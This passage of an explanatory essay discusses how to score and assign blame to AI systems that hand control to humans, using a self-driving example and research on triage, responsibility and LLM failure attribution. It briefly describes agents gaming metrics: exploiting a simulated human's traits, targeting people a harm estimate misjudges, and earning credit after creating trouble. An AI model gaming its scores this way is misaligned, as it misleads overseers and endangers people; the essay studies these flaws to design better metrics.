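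Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues also assumed that people drive the same way whether or not they have just taken over. Straitouri, Singla and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (2021). In one of their simulations, the human failed to notice cars at the moment of the switch, and the machine could never recognise stones. A system whose driving policy was fixed in advance gave the human control to avoid a stone, which put an inattentive driver in charge next to a car. A system that kept training alongside the human learned to keep control at that point.

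The harm rule calls for this behavior when taking over makes people perform worse, though from outside it looks like clinging to control. Learning it took up to 260,000 simulated trips, with a few lines of code standing in for the human. Real people would need to replace that code at some point, because a system can otherwise learn to rely on traits of the simulated human, as the telecom agent did with an unusually patient simulated customer.

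### Charging for the change in risk

Scores that follow outcomes are noisy mainly because the result of a handoff depends on what the human happens to do next. A score could avoid this by holding each party responsible only for how much its own move changed the expected harm. Bartling and Fischbacher measured responsibility in a similar way in their delegation game.

Handing over to the dozing driver raises the expected harm from 10 to 32, so the car is immediately penalized 22, whether or not he crashes. If he crashes, the harm rises from the 30 expected of him to 100, and the additional 70 is counted against him. If he doesn't crash, he is credited with 30. By the same calculation, the car is credited with 7 for handing over to the alert driver and penalized 2 for handing over in fog.

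These charges favour exactly the same handoffs as a full share, because the only difference is that they subtract the 10 points that would have been charged for keeping control. They are also much less noisy, and the driver keeps his reason to take care. In theory, this looks like the best repair.

Comparing a handover with what the same software would have done if it had kept control can reward worse software. Suppose a worse version fails half the time when it keeps control. Handing over to the alert driver then cuts the expected harm from 50 to 3, a gain of 47, so a company that picked the version with the highest score would pick the worse one. Every version should instead be compared with the same figure, such as how an average human would have done on the whole trip. That also stops a car from driving into trouble and then earning credit for calling for help.

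The more serious weakness is that the score now consists of estimates. A model's reported confidence can help estimate p, but it contains no information about the human. And an agent trained against an estimate of q will find the people for whom the estimate is wrong. In some of the Autopilot crashes NHTSA investigated, the drivers held the wheel but didn't react. A score that took hands on the wheel as proof of alertness would have misjudged them. It would also give the car a penalty of 3 for handing over to the dozing driver, when the correct penalty is 32.

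Real outcomes can't be distorted in this way, so it seems sensible to use estimates for day-to-day training and actual crashes after handoffs to check that the estimates are accurate for each kind of driver.

### Dividing blame after the fact

Once investigators know that a task failed, they can use one of several formal theories to assess who caused the failure. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares methods for dividing blame among agents who act in turn. It concludes that no single method is best, because some properties that people might want in a method conflict with others.

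Suppose a car hands over late, the driver reacts slowly, and the crash happens only because both went wrong. If each party's blame is the harm it could have prevented by itself, each is to blame for the whole crash, and the total is 200%. If either mistake would have been enough to cause the crash, neither party could have prevented it alone, so the total is zero. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging each party's contribution over every order in which the mistakes could be added. The total is then always 100%, but each party gets half the blame in both cases, and at that share the car still hands over in fog.

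Some definitions also consider what an agent knew. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which deals with blame for particular events rather than average performance, describes a definition by Friedenberg and Halpern in which an agent's blame depends on its beliefs about what causes what. That is reasonable in court, but a metric based on it could give a developer a better score for leaving out a car's driver-facing camera, because the car then couldn't detect that the driver was asleep.

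Teams of language-model agents leave full transcripts, so researchers have tried to automate the investigation. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the usual task as reading the transcript of a failed run and finding the earliest step whose error caused the failure. Step accuracy is how often a method finds that step, and agent accuracy is how often it names the agent that took it, which is easier because an agent may act many times. *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (2026) reports that even the strongest models have limited accuracy at this task, because runs are long and errors spread from one agent to the next.

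Part of the trouble may be that there is no single right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that most failures have several plausible causes, and finds that language models do well when they give several answers and the test accepts more than one. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that more than one step can count as having made the difference, and follows the convention of blaming the earliest.

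Under that convention, if the car hands over to the dozing driver ten seconds before reaching a stopped lorry, and would have stopped in time by itself, the handoff is the earliest decisive error and the car gets the blame. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for the same task, instead uses the point at which failure becomes inevitable. The driver could still wake up and brake after the handoff, so the crash becomes inevitable only later, while he has control. Scoring by that definition would bring back most of the in-control metric's flaw, since only a handoff in the last second or so would count against the car.

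Tracing errors also matter because they lower s, but even a low s is enough to stop the handoff to the dozing driver. A mediocre investigator could therefore deter the worst handoffs, as long as its mistakes were random and the car couldn't learn which transcripts confuse it.
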